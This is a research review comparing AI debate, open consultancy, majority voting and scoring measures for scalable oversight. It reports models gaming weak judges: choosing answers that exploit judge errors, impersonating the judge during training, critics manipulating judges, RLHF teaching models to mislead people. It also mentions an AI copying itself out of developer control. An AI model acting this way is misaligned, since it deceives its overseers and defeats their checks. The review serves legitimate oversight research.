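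The result also depends on the noise being unpredictable. If the consultant could foresee every rating, it would choose whichever answer was going to get the higher one, and its accuracy would fall to debate's 56%. A more realistic danger is that the judge's errors follow a pattern. If the judge believes a popular misconception on a tenth of the questions, and the consultant can tell which ones, it will learn to choose the wrong answer on all of those questions.

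Roger gives two more examples in which debate does worse. In the first, the debaters quote from a large collection of texts, but the judge reads only Spanish and the debaters don't know this. Few of the quotations are in Spanish, so the judge is right only about 50% of the time. A consultant always does best by choosing the right answer, in case the judge can read the evidence for it. In the second, nobody can tell whether a mathematical statement is true without a long calculation. A consultant can do the calculation before choosing an answer, but a debater with an assigned side has little reason to do it honestly, because half the time the result would support the opponent.

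### Akbir Khan's objections

Roger's examples assume that an argument is as convincing in a debate as it is in a consultancy. Akbir Khan disputed this in a comment on the post, using the question of whether the square root of 3 is rational. A strong model could write a plausible proof for either answer, and a judge who isn't a mathematician might accept whichever one they read. In a debate, the judge has to choose between the two proofs, and each side can point out errors in the other's. The judge's probabilities for the two answers also add up to 1 in a debate, which they don't have to do across two separate consultancies.

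Khan's second objection is that truth may have no advantage when no opponent rebuts the consultant. If the judge finds the arguments for the true and false answers equally convincing, the reward gives the consultant no reason to choose the true one. The noisy-judge example doesn't address this problem, because it assumes that truth has an advantage in consultancy and that putting the two arguments side by side changes nothing.

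Roger conceded that open consultancy will probably work less well than debate for very capable models, largely because arguments often need to respond to each other. But he argued that only experiments can show when this starts to matter. The post also lists dangers that open consultancy shares with debate. A model might do serious harm in a few actions before training corrects it, or deliberately avoid giving good arguments so that training never reinforces them. It might also be so persuasive that truth no longer has any advantage.

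Despite these objections, Khan considered open consultancy a better baseline for AI control, the study of how to use models safely even if they are working against their operators. The main worry in that field is a model's intentions. Khan expected plausible falsehoods to be a bigger problem in scalable oversight, where the judge lacks the expertise to check an argument.

### A debate in which the models also choose

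The researcher who defended equal odds in random consultancy separately argued, under the same post, that a model trained through debate should also learn to choose the answer it expects to win with and defend it against the next most promising one. The fair comparison for open consultancy would therefore be open debate, in which the models also choose their answers.

Open consultancy differs from ordinary debate in two ways, because the consultant chooses which answer to defend and has no opponent. If the consultant did better, the choice alone might explain it. Open consultancy differs from open debate only in lacking an opponent, which makes it a good diagnostic baseline as well as a realistic one. Roger agreed that training on the results of debates would bring the same benefits.

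They still disagreed about reasoning before choosing an answer. The researcher thought debaters could do this too. Roger replied that working towards an answer is a good way to justify the right one but may be a terrible way to build a case for the wrong one. As a compromise, Roger suggested showing the judge the consultant's reasoning as evidence in a debate.

### Results when the model defends its own answer

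Kenton and colleagues tested prompted versions of both protocols in 2024. In their open debate, a debater called the protagonist defends the answer it chooses, and an opponent has to defend the other one. The protagonist chose correctly on 88% of the questions with a hidden text, 84% of those with nothing hidden and 71% of those with images.

Judges usually sided with the model's choice more often after a consultancy than after a debate, and never less often. Judges in open consultancy were slightly more accurate than those in debate when the model was right, but much less accurate when it was wrong. Kenton and colleagues say that judges found the consultant equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong.

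By the calculation in the previous section, a judge like that can't do better than always deferring to the consultant. If the consultant is right 84% of the time, a judge who follows it in 90% of cases, regardless of whether it is right, would score 77%.

Debate was much better at exposing the model's mistakes, but it didn't make judges more accurate overall. On questions with a hidden text, judges were more accurate after open consultancy than after open debate. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and the weaker judges did worse with debate. Debate had beaten random consultancy on every task in the same study, so changing the baseline removed debate's advantage and sometimes reversed it.

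This is because the model is right on 84% of the questions, so each point of accuracy that debate loses on those questions cancels out a gain of more than 5 points on the other 16%.

| Questions | Model's choice was right | Gain needed on its wrong answers for each point lost on its right ones |
|---|---|---|
| Text hidden from the judge | 88% | 7.3 points |
| Nothing hidden | 84% | 5.3 points |
| Text with images | 71% | 2.4 points |

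Kenton and colleagues think that noticing the model's mistakes probably matters most if the verdicts are used for training. A judge who believes wrong answers as readily as right ones would reinforce the model's existing mistakes. That is a good reason to prefer debate, but the experiment didn't measure the effect of training on these verdicts.

Kenton and colleagues assigned the models their answers in these sessions instead of letting them choose. They had already run two consultancies on each question, one for each answer. They then asked the consultant model the question directly and kept only the session in which its assigned answer matched its own. They selected the debate protagonists in the same way. This reasonably approximates a model that defends what it believes, but it can't show which answer a model would pick if it were trying to persuade the judge, which is what Roger's argument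 is about.

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) did let models choose a side with the judge in mind. They asked four models about moral dilemmas and other contested questions, and kept the 145 on which every model gave consistent answers. Before each session, they described to the model a judge whose outlook conflicted with its own view, then asked which side it wanted to defend. The models tended to choose the side the judge would favour, in both debate and consultancy.

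Having an opponent therefore didn't stop the models from choosing a side to please the judge. But Carro and colleagues also found that models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed, which modestly supports Roger's assumption that sincere arguments are easier to make. The questions had no right answers, though, and nobody trained the models on the verdicts. The judge that gave the verdicts was also told to be objective and not to play the character described.

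### What happens when training rewards the choice

In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a model learns from a weaker judge's approval of its mathematics solutions. Without a critic, the experiment is close to Roger's full proposal, because the model chooses its own answers and the team measures their accuracy. With a critic, it is close to the open debate the researcher asked for.

To test scheming directly, Kenton and colleagues told the model to give wrong answers, then trained it on the judge's approval as usual. At first it obeyed, and sometimes revealed the instruction by writing that it was supposed to be wrong. Later it ignored the instruction and solved the problems properly, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as without the instruction. With a deliberately weakened judge, this took roughly 20% of the training. Winning approval was apparently easier with correct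 solutions than with false ones, as Roger had predicted. Kenton and colleagues call the test relatively mild, since an instruction is probably easier to override than a goal the model has learned.

The advantage of truth didn't last. Without a critic, the model learned to impersonate the judge, and its accuracy fell. It impersonated the judge in about 90% of its solutions 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by the 60% mark. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

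The noisy-judge example leaves out this kind of failure, where the judge's errors weren't random and the consultant learned to cause them. Kenton and colleagues also found that when a model was trained on fewer problems, its skill at persuading the judge carried over to new problems more easily than its skill at mathematics. They suggest that a judge has similar weaknesses on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. A judge that stays the same throughout training may therefore normally make predictable errors.

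### Training on human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how RLHF affects people's ability to judge a model's answers. They trained a small model to choose one of two answers to a question about a story and argue for it. This training used two different reward models based on human judgments. They trained another model to write programs and rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests. People then had 3 minutes to judge each answer, with access to the story, or 10 minutes to judge each program.

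| Task and source of reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. After training on the stories, the models argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. Wen and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF can teach a model to mislead people without anyone intending it.

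However, the training wasn't ordinary. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) inspected the code and found that the reward models never saw the stories. The model being trained saw only the beginning of each story, which in 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. When they repeated one of the runs, the model learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

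Chandna and colleagues then gave the story to both the model and the reward model, and switched to a newer model that could read longer texts. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories short again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the story. They reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the tests with people. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

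Roger's argument fits both results. A consultant that doesn't know the answer can't choose the truth, and a judge who doesn't know it either has little reason to reward it. In the original experiment, the consultant could increase its reward only by arguing better. Once both the consultant and the judge had the story, correct answers earned more reward, and the consultant learned to give them.

The corrected experiment still doesn't test the case that matters most for oversight, in which the consultant has read the story and the judge hasn't. Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that they had withheld the story from the reward model because judges in earlier debate experiments couldn't read it either. But those judges saw verified quotations, and their consultants had read the whole text.

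Roger predicted, with 70% confidence, that trained open consultancy would beat both random consultancy and debate on these stories. For very hard science questions, Roger gave even odds that it would beat both if the consultant reasoned before choosing an answer. In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues trained consultants on the stories, with a judge who couldn't read the stories, but they assigned the answers at random, so the consultants couldn't choose to defend the correct one.

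## Giving the baseline equal computation and equal tuning

Even a realistic baseline such as open consultancy can have hidden disadvantages. The proposed method often makes more model calls, and its designers have usually spent longer on its prompts than on the baseline's. Part of the reported gain then comes from the extra calls or better prompts, which might have helped the baseline just as much.

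Extra model calls can raise accuracy without any debate. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each two-choice question correctly. If it answers each question nine times independently, the majority answer will be correct 73% of the time. A method that makes nine calls should therefore have to beat 73%, rather than the 60% from a single call.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, give an example of a baseline handicapped by its prompt. An earlier study had tested self-correction, in which a model criticises and revises its own answer, on the task of writing sentences using 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt didn't clearly say that the model had to use all of them, but the feedback step asked it to look for missing ones. When Huang and colleagues reran the experiment with GPT-3.5, self-correction raised the share of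 concepts used from 53.0% to 61.1%. They then put the full requirement in the first prompt. The model's first attempt used 81.8% of the concepts, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1%.

### Debate on code and logic problems

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues compared debate with open consultancy and tested whether less computation or less tuning put the baseline at a disadvantage, though not on every task. They used 976 competitive-programming problems, where hidden tests show whether a program is right, and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where the solver must work out a rule from a few example grids and produce the exact output grid.

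In both protocols, a stronger model proposes a solution and defends it over two rounds of speeches, and a weaker judge with access to the whole problem decides whether the solution is correct. In debate, a second copy of the stronger model acts as a critic, first indicating whether it agrees with the solution and then giving its own speeches. The experimenters generally reused solutions across both protocols, so a difference in score came from what the judge read after the solution.

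They scored the judge by macro-F1 because accuracy would have rewarded it for approving everything. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for correct and wrong solutions, so both classes count equally, however rare one is. The F1 score for a class is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either one is low. For wrong solutions, precision is the share of the solutions the judge labeled wrong that were wrong, and recall is the share of wrong solutions that the judge labeled wrong.

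Suppose 74 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that approves all 100 is 74% accurate. Its F1 is 0.85 for correct solutions but 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.43. Another judge approves 56 of the 74 correct solutions and rejects 18 of the 26 wrong ones. It is also 74% accurate, but its macro-F1 is 0.70.

The table gives debate's gain in macro-F1 for each pair of models, with error rates for comparison. The critic's errors are cases where it agreed with a wrong solution or disagreed with a correct one.

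| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge's errors, consultancy | Judge's errors, debate | Critic's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 20% | 12% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 19% | 8% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 30% | 19% | 22% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 18% | 17% | 20% |
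| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 24% | 22% | 24% |

Debate helped in the first three pairs, mostly by stopping the judge from approving wrong solutions. The two logic gains are imprecise because there were only 120 puzzles, and either could plausibly be as small as 6 points. The experiment found no effect in the last two pairs, but it could have missed an effect of 3 to 5 points.

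### When the critic helped

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps only if the critic is better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the problem and the solution. The judge must also check what the critic says instead of just summarising it.

In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was at most slightly better than the judge. Every stronger model, including the ones in those two pairs, was better at checking solutions than at producing them. A critic with that ability is therefore useful only if the judge can't check solutions just as well.

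One of the programming problems gives an example of a useful critique. The task is to construct a tree with a given number of nodes and a given sum of subtree sizes. For three nodes, the minimum sum is 5, but the proposed program accepted sums of 3 and 4. Without a critic, the judge reran the sample inputs and approved the program. After the critic pointed out the minimum, the judge wrote its own three-node test and found the bug.

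The gpt-oss judge did the opposite on another problem, where the right output for an input of 0 was 1 but the program printed 4. The critic raised this input, but the judge incorrectly replied that the program had a special rule for 0 and approved it with 99% confidence.

The team had Claude Opus review transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict, to measure how often the judge did its own checking. In the three successful pairs, it did so in at least 88% of these transcripts under both protocols. With gpt-oss, the rate fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate, and with the smaller Qwen pair it fell from 67% to 53%. No person spot-checked these labels, but the drop for gpt-oss is too large for a few labelling errors to explain. A bigger limitation is that both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show whether one matters more.

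The error rates also suggest that accepting the critic's opinion unchecked would be a hard baseline to beat. In the three successful pairs, the judge's error rate after debate was within 3 points of the critic's, so a developer could have dropped the judge and done about as well. This is deference again, but to the critic instead of the proposer. It would be risky if the critic might be dishonest, but the experiment didn't test dishonest critics, and the critics it used were free to agree with a correct solution.

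### A better prompt for the baseline

The judge's original prompt contained four pieces of advice: to work through an example independently, to treat the proposer's defence as biased, to find a specific failing input before rejecting a program, and to lean towards approval when in doubt. After noticing that the judge sometimes invented counterexamples and rejected programs that both the proposer and the critic had correctly called sound, the team removed all four and collected new verdicts on the same transcripts. They also tried a stronger judge, the same 122B model that had written the arguments.

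| Judge and prompt | Consultancy (macro-F1) | Debate (macro-F1) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 points (p = 0.12) |

Debate's score barely changed, so almost all of the difference came from the baseline. With the original judge, about half of the 14-point gain disappeared when the baseline got a better prompt. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate for this pair, so their successful results range from about 7 to 16 points.

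The smaller gains with the 122B judge matter less for scalable oversight, which assumes a weaker judge, than for a developer who already has the larger model and only wants to check today's programs. Even for that developer, debate with the 35B judge scored slightly higher than consultancy with the 122B judge, so adding a critic helped slightly more than upgrading the judge.

The simpler prompt didn't help every model. With the gpt-oss judge, it lowered the score for consultancy from 0.777 to 0.753 and for debate from 0.787 to 0.732, partly because the judge gave 13% of its debate verdicts in a format the software couldn't read, up from under 1%. A prompt can suit one protocol better than the other, so using the same prompt for both doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. The team didn't try the simpler prompt on the logic puzzles, so some of the 14.0- and 15.7-point gains there may also come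 from a badly prompted baseline.

### A second consultant or a single critique

Debate uses two copies of the stronger model, while consultancy uses one. To match this on the programming problems, Elasky and colleagues added a second consultant, which wrote and defended a separate solution. They report that going from one consultant to two changed the results by +2.1 and −5.6 points and didn't close the gap to debate.

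For the larger Qwen pair, macro-F1 rose from 0.695 to 0.717, which could be chance (p = 0.24). Debate with the original prompt scored 0.833, still about 12 points higher. For the smaller pair, the score fell from 0.694 to 0.638, but debate had no lead to explain, so the control is informative only for the larger pair.

It is also a weak way to use the extra computation, because the second consultant defended its own solution and the judge never got a second opinion on the first one. In double consultancy with assigned sides, the second consultant at least argues for the opposite answer. A stronger control would collect several verdicts from the judge on the same solution and take the majority.

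The team didn't run a second consultant on the logic puzzles, but another comparison largely addresses the concern about computation there. They removed all the speeches and showed the judge only the solution and the critic's first response. The computation figures below are estimates per problem and exclude writing the solution, which every protocol needs.

| Stronger model | Full consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
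|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, code | $0.035, 20% errors | $0.021, 11% errors | $0.059, 12% errors |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, logic | $0.22, 19% errors | $0.13, 9% errors | $0.49, 8% errors |
| Claude Opus 4.6, logic | $1.48, 30% errors | $0.76, 20% errors | $1.55, 19% errors |

A single critique did about as well as a full debate and used less computation than consultancy in all three pairs, so extra computation can't explain the critic's advantage over a consultant. The result also makes a single critique the right baseline for claims that the back-and-forth of debate helps. In these experiments, the judge reached the same verdict with and without the speeches on 94–99% of problems. The speeches might still be useful in training, which the team didn't test.

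Giving both methods equal computation can mislead if that amount doesn't suit the baseline. In an earlier study, Elasky and Nakasako had GPT-5-mini argue about ARC-AGI puzzles before a weaker judge, GPT-5-nano. In one version, the model wrote four drafts of each speech and used the one that scored highest. This raised the judge's accuracy after debate from 72.6% to 80.1%, but lowered it after consultancy from 78.0% to 75.0%. With four drafts each, debate led by 5.1 points. If each protocol had used the number of drafts that suited it better, debate would have led by only 2.1 points.

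That was also the only one of 16 conditions in which debate won; it lost in 11 and tied in 4. Showing the judge only the proposed answers, with no arguments, generally did as well as or better than either protocol, so the baseline that used the least computation was also one of the strongest.

### Discussion against majority voting

In a separate group of studies, "debate" means that several models answer a question, read one another's answers, and revise their own over a few rounds. The final answer is usually the majority choice. These studies aim for better answers rather than better supervision, and they don't use a weaker judge. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) is an early example, and acknowledges that the method requires more computation than other ways of prompting a model.

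The natural baseline is to sample the same number of answers from one model and take the majority, with no discussion. Huang and colleagues ran this comparison on school mathematics problems with GPT-3.5:

| Method | Answers generated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 1 | 76.7% |
| Majority vote | 3 | 82.5% |
| Discussion, one round | 6 | 83.2% |
| Majority vote | 6 | 85.3% |
| Discussion, two rounds | 9 | 83.0% |
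| Majority vote | 9 | 88.2% |

The original study compared a discussion among three models with a vote among three answers. Against that baseline, discussion does slightly better. But three models that discuss for two rounds generate nine answers, and a vote among nine answers beats the discussion by 5.2 points.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) found that voting could beat discussion even with less computation. The study took first answers from five models and either counted the votes immediately or let the models discuss their answers before the count. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single model averaged 72.1% over seven tests, the best form of discussion 73.8%, and voting 76.9%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%.

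Choi and colleagues also give a mathematical explanation. In their model, each participant keeps a tally for every possible answer and picks an answer with a probability proportional to its tally. Suppose each participant has a tally of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. A participant that then reads five answers sees, on average, three right and two wrong. Adding these to its tally gives 6 to 4 on average, which is still 60%. Individual participants may become more or less accurate, but the expected belief in the right answer stays the same. A process with this property is called a martingale.

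The proof assumes that participants count one another's answers without weighing the arguments. People who expect debate to work think that sound arguments are more convincing than flawed ones, which would shift the counts towards the correct answer. Choi and colleagues found that discussion improved when they gave correct answers more influence. Their theorem therefore shows that discussion helps only if participants favour correct answers over wrong ones, and the experiments suggest that small models mostly don't.

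Newer studies had similar results. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested 23 open models on mathematics, general knowledge and common sense. Accuracy averaged 80.4% for single answers, 84.4% for three rounds of discussion among three copies, and 84.8% for a vote among nine answers. Discussion corrected more mistakes than it introduced, but nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange, much as one critique was enough for the judges above. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that discussion was no more accurate than letting each model revise its answer alone.

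Discussion sometimes beats a majority vote. On a task of inferring attributes that the input only implies, *MADIAVE* (2025) reports 87.9% for discussion and 86.7% for a majority vote, with each method using ten GPT-4o calls. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) also found a slight average advantage for discussion. Both leads are far smaller than the gains over a single answer that made discussion look promising.

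These results apply only partly to oversight. Voting among a stronger model's answers is deference with more computation. It removes scattered mistakes, but not a wrong answer the model gives every time. Like deference, it is therefore a good baseline for claims about accuracy but a poor one for claims about catching a model's errors.

### Matching and reporting budgets

Matching the number of calls doesn't equalize computation, because calls differ in length. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiment, discussion and voting generated nearly the same amount of text, but discussion used 3.4 times as many tokens in total and took 1.6 times as long, because each model had to reread the others' answers every round. Researchers should report how much text the models read as well as how much they write, along with the cost and running time. If the judge is a person, their time is probably the most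 important figure.

Which computation to match also depends on when the method runs. In the 2026 training study by Kenton and colleagues, developers would keep only the proposer's first answer after training. The critic would then add no computation when the model is used, so a fair comparison has to match the computation used in training instead.

Researchers should test several compute budgets, because the ranking of methods can change with the budget. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, notes that comparisons at equal computation have favoured discussion at some budgets and voting at others. At each budget, researchers should spend the baseline's computation in whatever way works best for it, such as more votes, longer reasoning or a better judge. They should choose this on practice questions, since choosing on the test questions would inflate the baseline's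 score.

Effort on prompts is harder to measure, but researchers can give each side the same number of attempts on the practice questions and compare the best version of each. A lie detector, for example, should have to beat a model judge with a well-tuned prompt. Researchers should also report what they changed. Kenton and colleagues limited the length of the critic's visible messages because, in early runs without a limit, the critic learned to manipulate the judge and accuracy collapsed. They also tried several set-ups for the baseline, and the model learned to fool the judge in all of them. If they hadn't reported this, a reader couldn't tell whether debate won because it was better or because it was tuned more.

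Technical faults can also put the proposed method at a disadvantage. Ferreira and colleagues found that some of their discussions were too long for the models to read in full, and the software had given no warning. Discussion trailed voting by 1.8 points before they fixed this and was about level with it afterwards.

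## How the choice of score changes the ranking

In the opening section's invented example, the judge gave the correct answer a higher probability under deference than under any other protocol. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that this probability is the wrong measure if a developer plans to train a model on the judge's verdicts. Training responds to the difference in reward between true and false answers. A judge who accepts everything rewards both equally, so training on the verdicts does not make the model more truthful, however accurate they are.

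### Agent score difference

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose a measure called the agent score difference. Experimenters run each question twice, with the model arguing for the true answer in one run and the false answer in the other. The model's score in each run is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives to the answer it defended:

agent score difference = log P(true answer, when the model argues for it) − log P(false answer, when the model argues for it)

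A positive value means that telling the truth scores higher than lying, and a negative value means the opposite. With natural logarithms, a value of 1.10 means that the judge gives a true answer three times the probability it gives a false one.

The table applies this to the invented example, assuming that the judge assigns a probability of 0.75 to the true answer after every debate. When the judge works alone, the model's score depends only on whether its answer matches the judge's.

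| Protocol | Probability a true answer earns | Probability a false answer earns | Agent score difference | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Judge alone | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Consultancy | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.60 random, 0.76 open |
| Deference | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |

Deference falls from first place to last. Random and open consultancy now have the same score, because the measure ignores how often the adviser defends each answer. Consultancy falls well below the judge working alone, since the adviser makes both lies and truths more believable.

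The agent score difference makes the naive judge a fairer baseline in experiments that hide a text from the judge. A protocol that passes on any of the text has an advantage over the naive judge when the score is accuracy. Under the agent score difference, extra information helps only if it favours the truth, and a consultant can quote the same text to support a lie. The comparison also matches a choice developers face, since the naive judge stands for supervised learning on people's own answers, which will lack the hidden information too. Still, a naive judge who can only guess scores 0, which is easy to beat.

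### A test on school mathematics

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o-mini was the only judge. The five agents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. The team used the Brier score, which penalises squared error, instead of the logarithm, so their results aren't on the same scale as the invented results.

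The experiment tested four versions each of debate and consultancy, varying the number of turns and the order of speaking. It also tested a simple model of human feedback, in which the judge reads a case for one answer and can't ask questions. The expected judge score in the table is the judge's average score, weighted by how likely the model is to argue for each answer. Values closer to 0 are better.

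| Protocol | Agent score difference | Expected judge score |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 | −0.16 to −0.14 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 | −0.24 |
| Simple human feedback | 1.23 | −0.34 |
| Consultancy | 0.28 to 0.37 | −0.63 to −0.55 |

Debate ranked first, but it beat the judge alone by less than 0.2. Simple human feedback did no better than the judge alone, and consultancy did far worse.

The consultancy result is surprising because consultancy differs from simple human feedback mainly in letting the judge ask questions. The researchers suggest that conversation made the judge easier to manipulate. But they also told consultants that neither the answer nor the arguments had to be correct, while they told the other models to look for a plausible interpretation that would make their answer right. These different instructions may explain some of the gap.

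Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also calculated each agent's average score, called the expected agent score, as a measure of its capability. In debate, agents with a higher expected score also had a larger agent score difference, with slopes between 0.7 and 2.0. The researchers take this as a sign that debate will keep rewarding honesty as models improve. However, the slope was 12.1 for simple human feedback and ranged from −7.2 to 6.8 across the four versions of consultancy. With only five agents, these figures are weak evidence for any protocol.

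The researchers call the experiments small and demonstrative. Using only one judge model is a particular weakness, since Carro and colleagues found that debate raised accuracy for some judge models and lowered it for others. The judge could also see each problem in full, so the experiments don't test whether the naive judge is a fair baseline when information is hidden.

### Earlier experiments under the new score

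One can approximate the agent score difference for earlier experiments by using the share of judges who believed each answer in place of the judges' probabilities. In the 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, for example, judges believed about 88% of the human consultants who defended the right answer and 40% of those who defended the wrong one. The approximate difference is therefore ln(0.88/0.40) = 0.79.

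| Experiment | Accuracy, consultancy | Accuracy, debate | Rough score difference, consultancy | Rough score difference, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human advisers | 74% | 84% | 0.79 | 1.66 |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | 80% | 78% | 1.74 | 1.27 |
| Rahman and colleagues, GPT-4o | 60% | 70% | 0.29 | 0.85 |

In the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues, judges were about as accurate after consultancy as they were in their first answers. But on the new score, consultancy was clearly lower, at 0.29 compared with 0.46 for first answers. So training a model on these judges' verdicts after consultancy would have rewarded honesty less than training it to agree with their initial opinions.

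With GPT-4, the score makes a 2-point difference in accuracy that could easily be chance look like a clear win for consultancy, mostly because the logarithm magnifies differences between small numbers. Judges believed GPT-4's lies in only about 5 of roughly 38 sessions, and three more successful lies would have removed the lead.

### Honest models and trained liars

The agent score difference does not account for how often a model lies, so it is a poor guide for a developer who has a mostly truthful model and wants correct answers today.

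Weighting the judge's score by the adviser's likely choices helps only if the weights are realistic. Suppose the adviser defends each answer in proportion to the probability the judge would then assign to it. It would defend the truth 57% of the time under consultancy and 50% under deference, and the judge would score 0.63 and 0.50, both below debate's 0.75. But if earlier training has made the adviser truthful 90% of the time regardless of what the judge rewards, deference scores 0.90. The ranking therefore depends on whether the adviser's honesty comes from the protocol or from something else.

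The measure also depends on models lying when instructed to, and a model that lies badly makes the truth look more rewarding than it would be against a skilled liar. This is probably why consultancy's rough score in the 2023 study was higher with GPT-4 than with people. Training can also produce tactics that a prompted model wouldn't try. For example, the model in the 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues learned to impersonate the judge. A measurement taken before training shows whether truth or lying is rewarded more only at the start, so researchers would need to repeat it as training continues.

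An average can also hide questions on which false answers score higher than true ones, such as those where the judge believes a popular misconception. Suppose true answers score 0.80 and false ones 0.60 on nine-tenths of the questions, but true answers score 0.50 and false ones 0.90 on the rest. The average agent score difference is still positive, at 0.14. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst cases as well, since one piece of vulnerable code that the judge misses might let an AI system copy itself out of its developer's control.

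Independent work gives some support to their case against accuracy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) compares several properties of reward models with how much a model's reward rose after one pass of training. The increase correlated strongly with the variance of the rewards (how widely they differed between outputs), while accuracy alone was sometimes a poor predictor. In one set of experiments, an average of variance and accuracy on the model's own outputs had a correlation of 0.81 with the increase. If a judge gives nearly the same reward to every output, a model has little to learn from, even if the judge ranks the outputs correctly. But high variance doesn't guarantee that true answers earn more reward.

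### Measuring the model after optimisation

Researchers can avoid instructing a model to lie by optimising it for the judge's approval and checking whether its answers improve. The research group Arcadia Alignment argues that the resulting model's accuracy matters for training, rather than the judge's.

To approximate training with less compute, the group had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker model then scored them. The group used these scores to calculate how accurate Sonnet would be if it always submitted the highest-scoring of several randomly drawn solutions, with more draws representing stronger optimisation.

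Without a critic, stronger optimisation on programming problems raised the share of solutions the judge approved but lowered the share that were correct. The same procedure raised accuracy by about 20 points on a set of visual logic puzzles. Adding a critic prevented the drop in correct solutions on the programming problems. This benefit came from having a critic, since choosing the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference to accuracy.

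The main analysis covers only 28 problems. Selecting from a fixed set of solutions also can't show a model learning a trick on one problem and using it on the next, as it might in real training.

In real training, a model can improve while its judge gets worse. Kenton and colleagues told a critic to mislead a deliberately weakened judge. Although the critic invented arithmetic errors and the judge often believed it, the proposer's accuracy rose about as much as with an ordinary critic. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the proposer became more accurate while the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

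A judge that is too harsh may still approve correct work more often than wrong work. If harsh criticism leads a judge to approve only 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, most of its verdicts on a good model will be mistaken. But a correct solution is still three times as likely to earn a reward, so the reward still encourages the model to get the answer right.

Judge accuracy can still be a sensible score if researchers measure it once the debaters are fully trained. *Synthetic Scalable Oversight*, a proposal to study oversight by training tiny models on artificial networks of claims, would assess debate this way. Fully trained debaters have had the chance to find the most effective lies, so a high score can't be due to clumsy lying. The proposal also warns that a protocol that rewards honesty on small problems may not do so on larger ones. The same caution applies to every score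 here, including an agent score difference measured on school mathematics.

### Matching the score to the purpose

When a judge approves or rejects a model's solutions, all these scores depend on *t*, the share of correct solutions the judge approves, and *f*, the share of wrong ones. The agent score difference is roughly log(*t*/*f*), and the judge's accuracy on the model's errors is 1 − *f*. Only overall accuracy also depends on how often the model is wrong. Here are three invented judges overseeing a model that is wrong 10% of the time:

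| Judge | Correct solutions approved | Wrong solutions approved | Overall accuracy | Agent score difference | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 90% | 0 | 0% |
| Careful | 90% | 20% | 89% | 1.50 | 80% |
| Harsh | 30% | 10% | 36% | 1.10 | 90% |

Each judge ranks first on one of the scores. For answering questions, overall accuracy is the right score, as long as the model is wrong about as often on the test as in real use. The judge that accepts everything ranks first on accuracy by one point, and would fall behind if the model were wrong slightly more often.

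The agent score difference is more informative for training, and the careful judge does best on that score. Researchers can use the score to compare protocols before training, with little compute. The accuracy of the trained model, which Kenton and colleagues measured in 2026, is better evidence when researchers have the resources to measure it.

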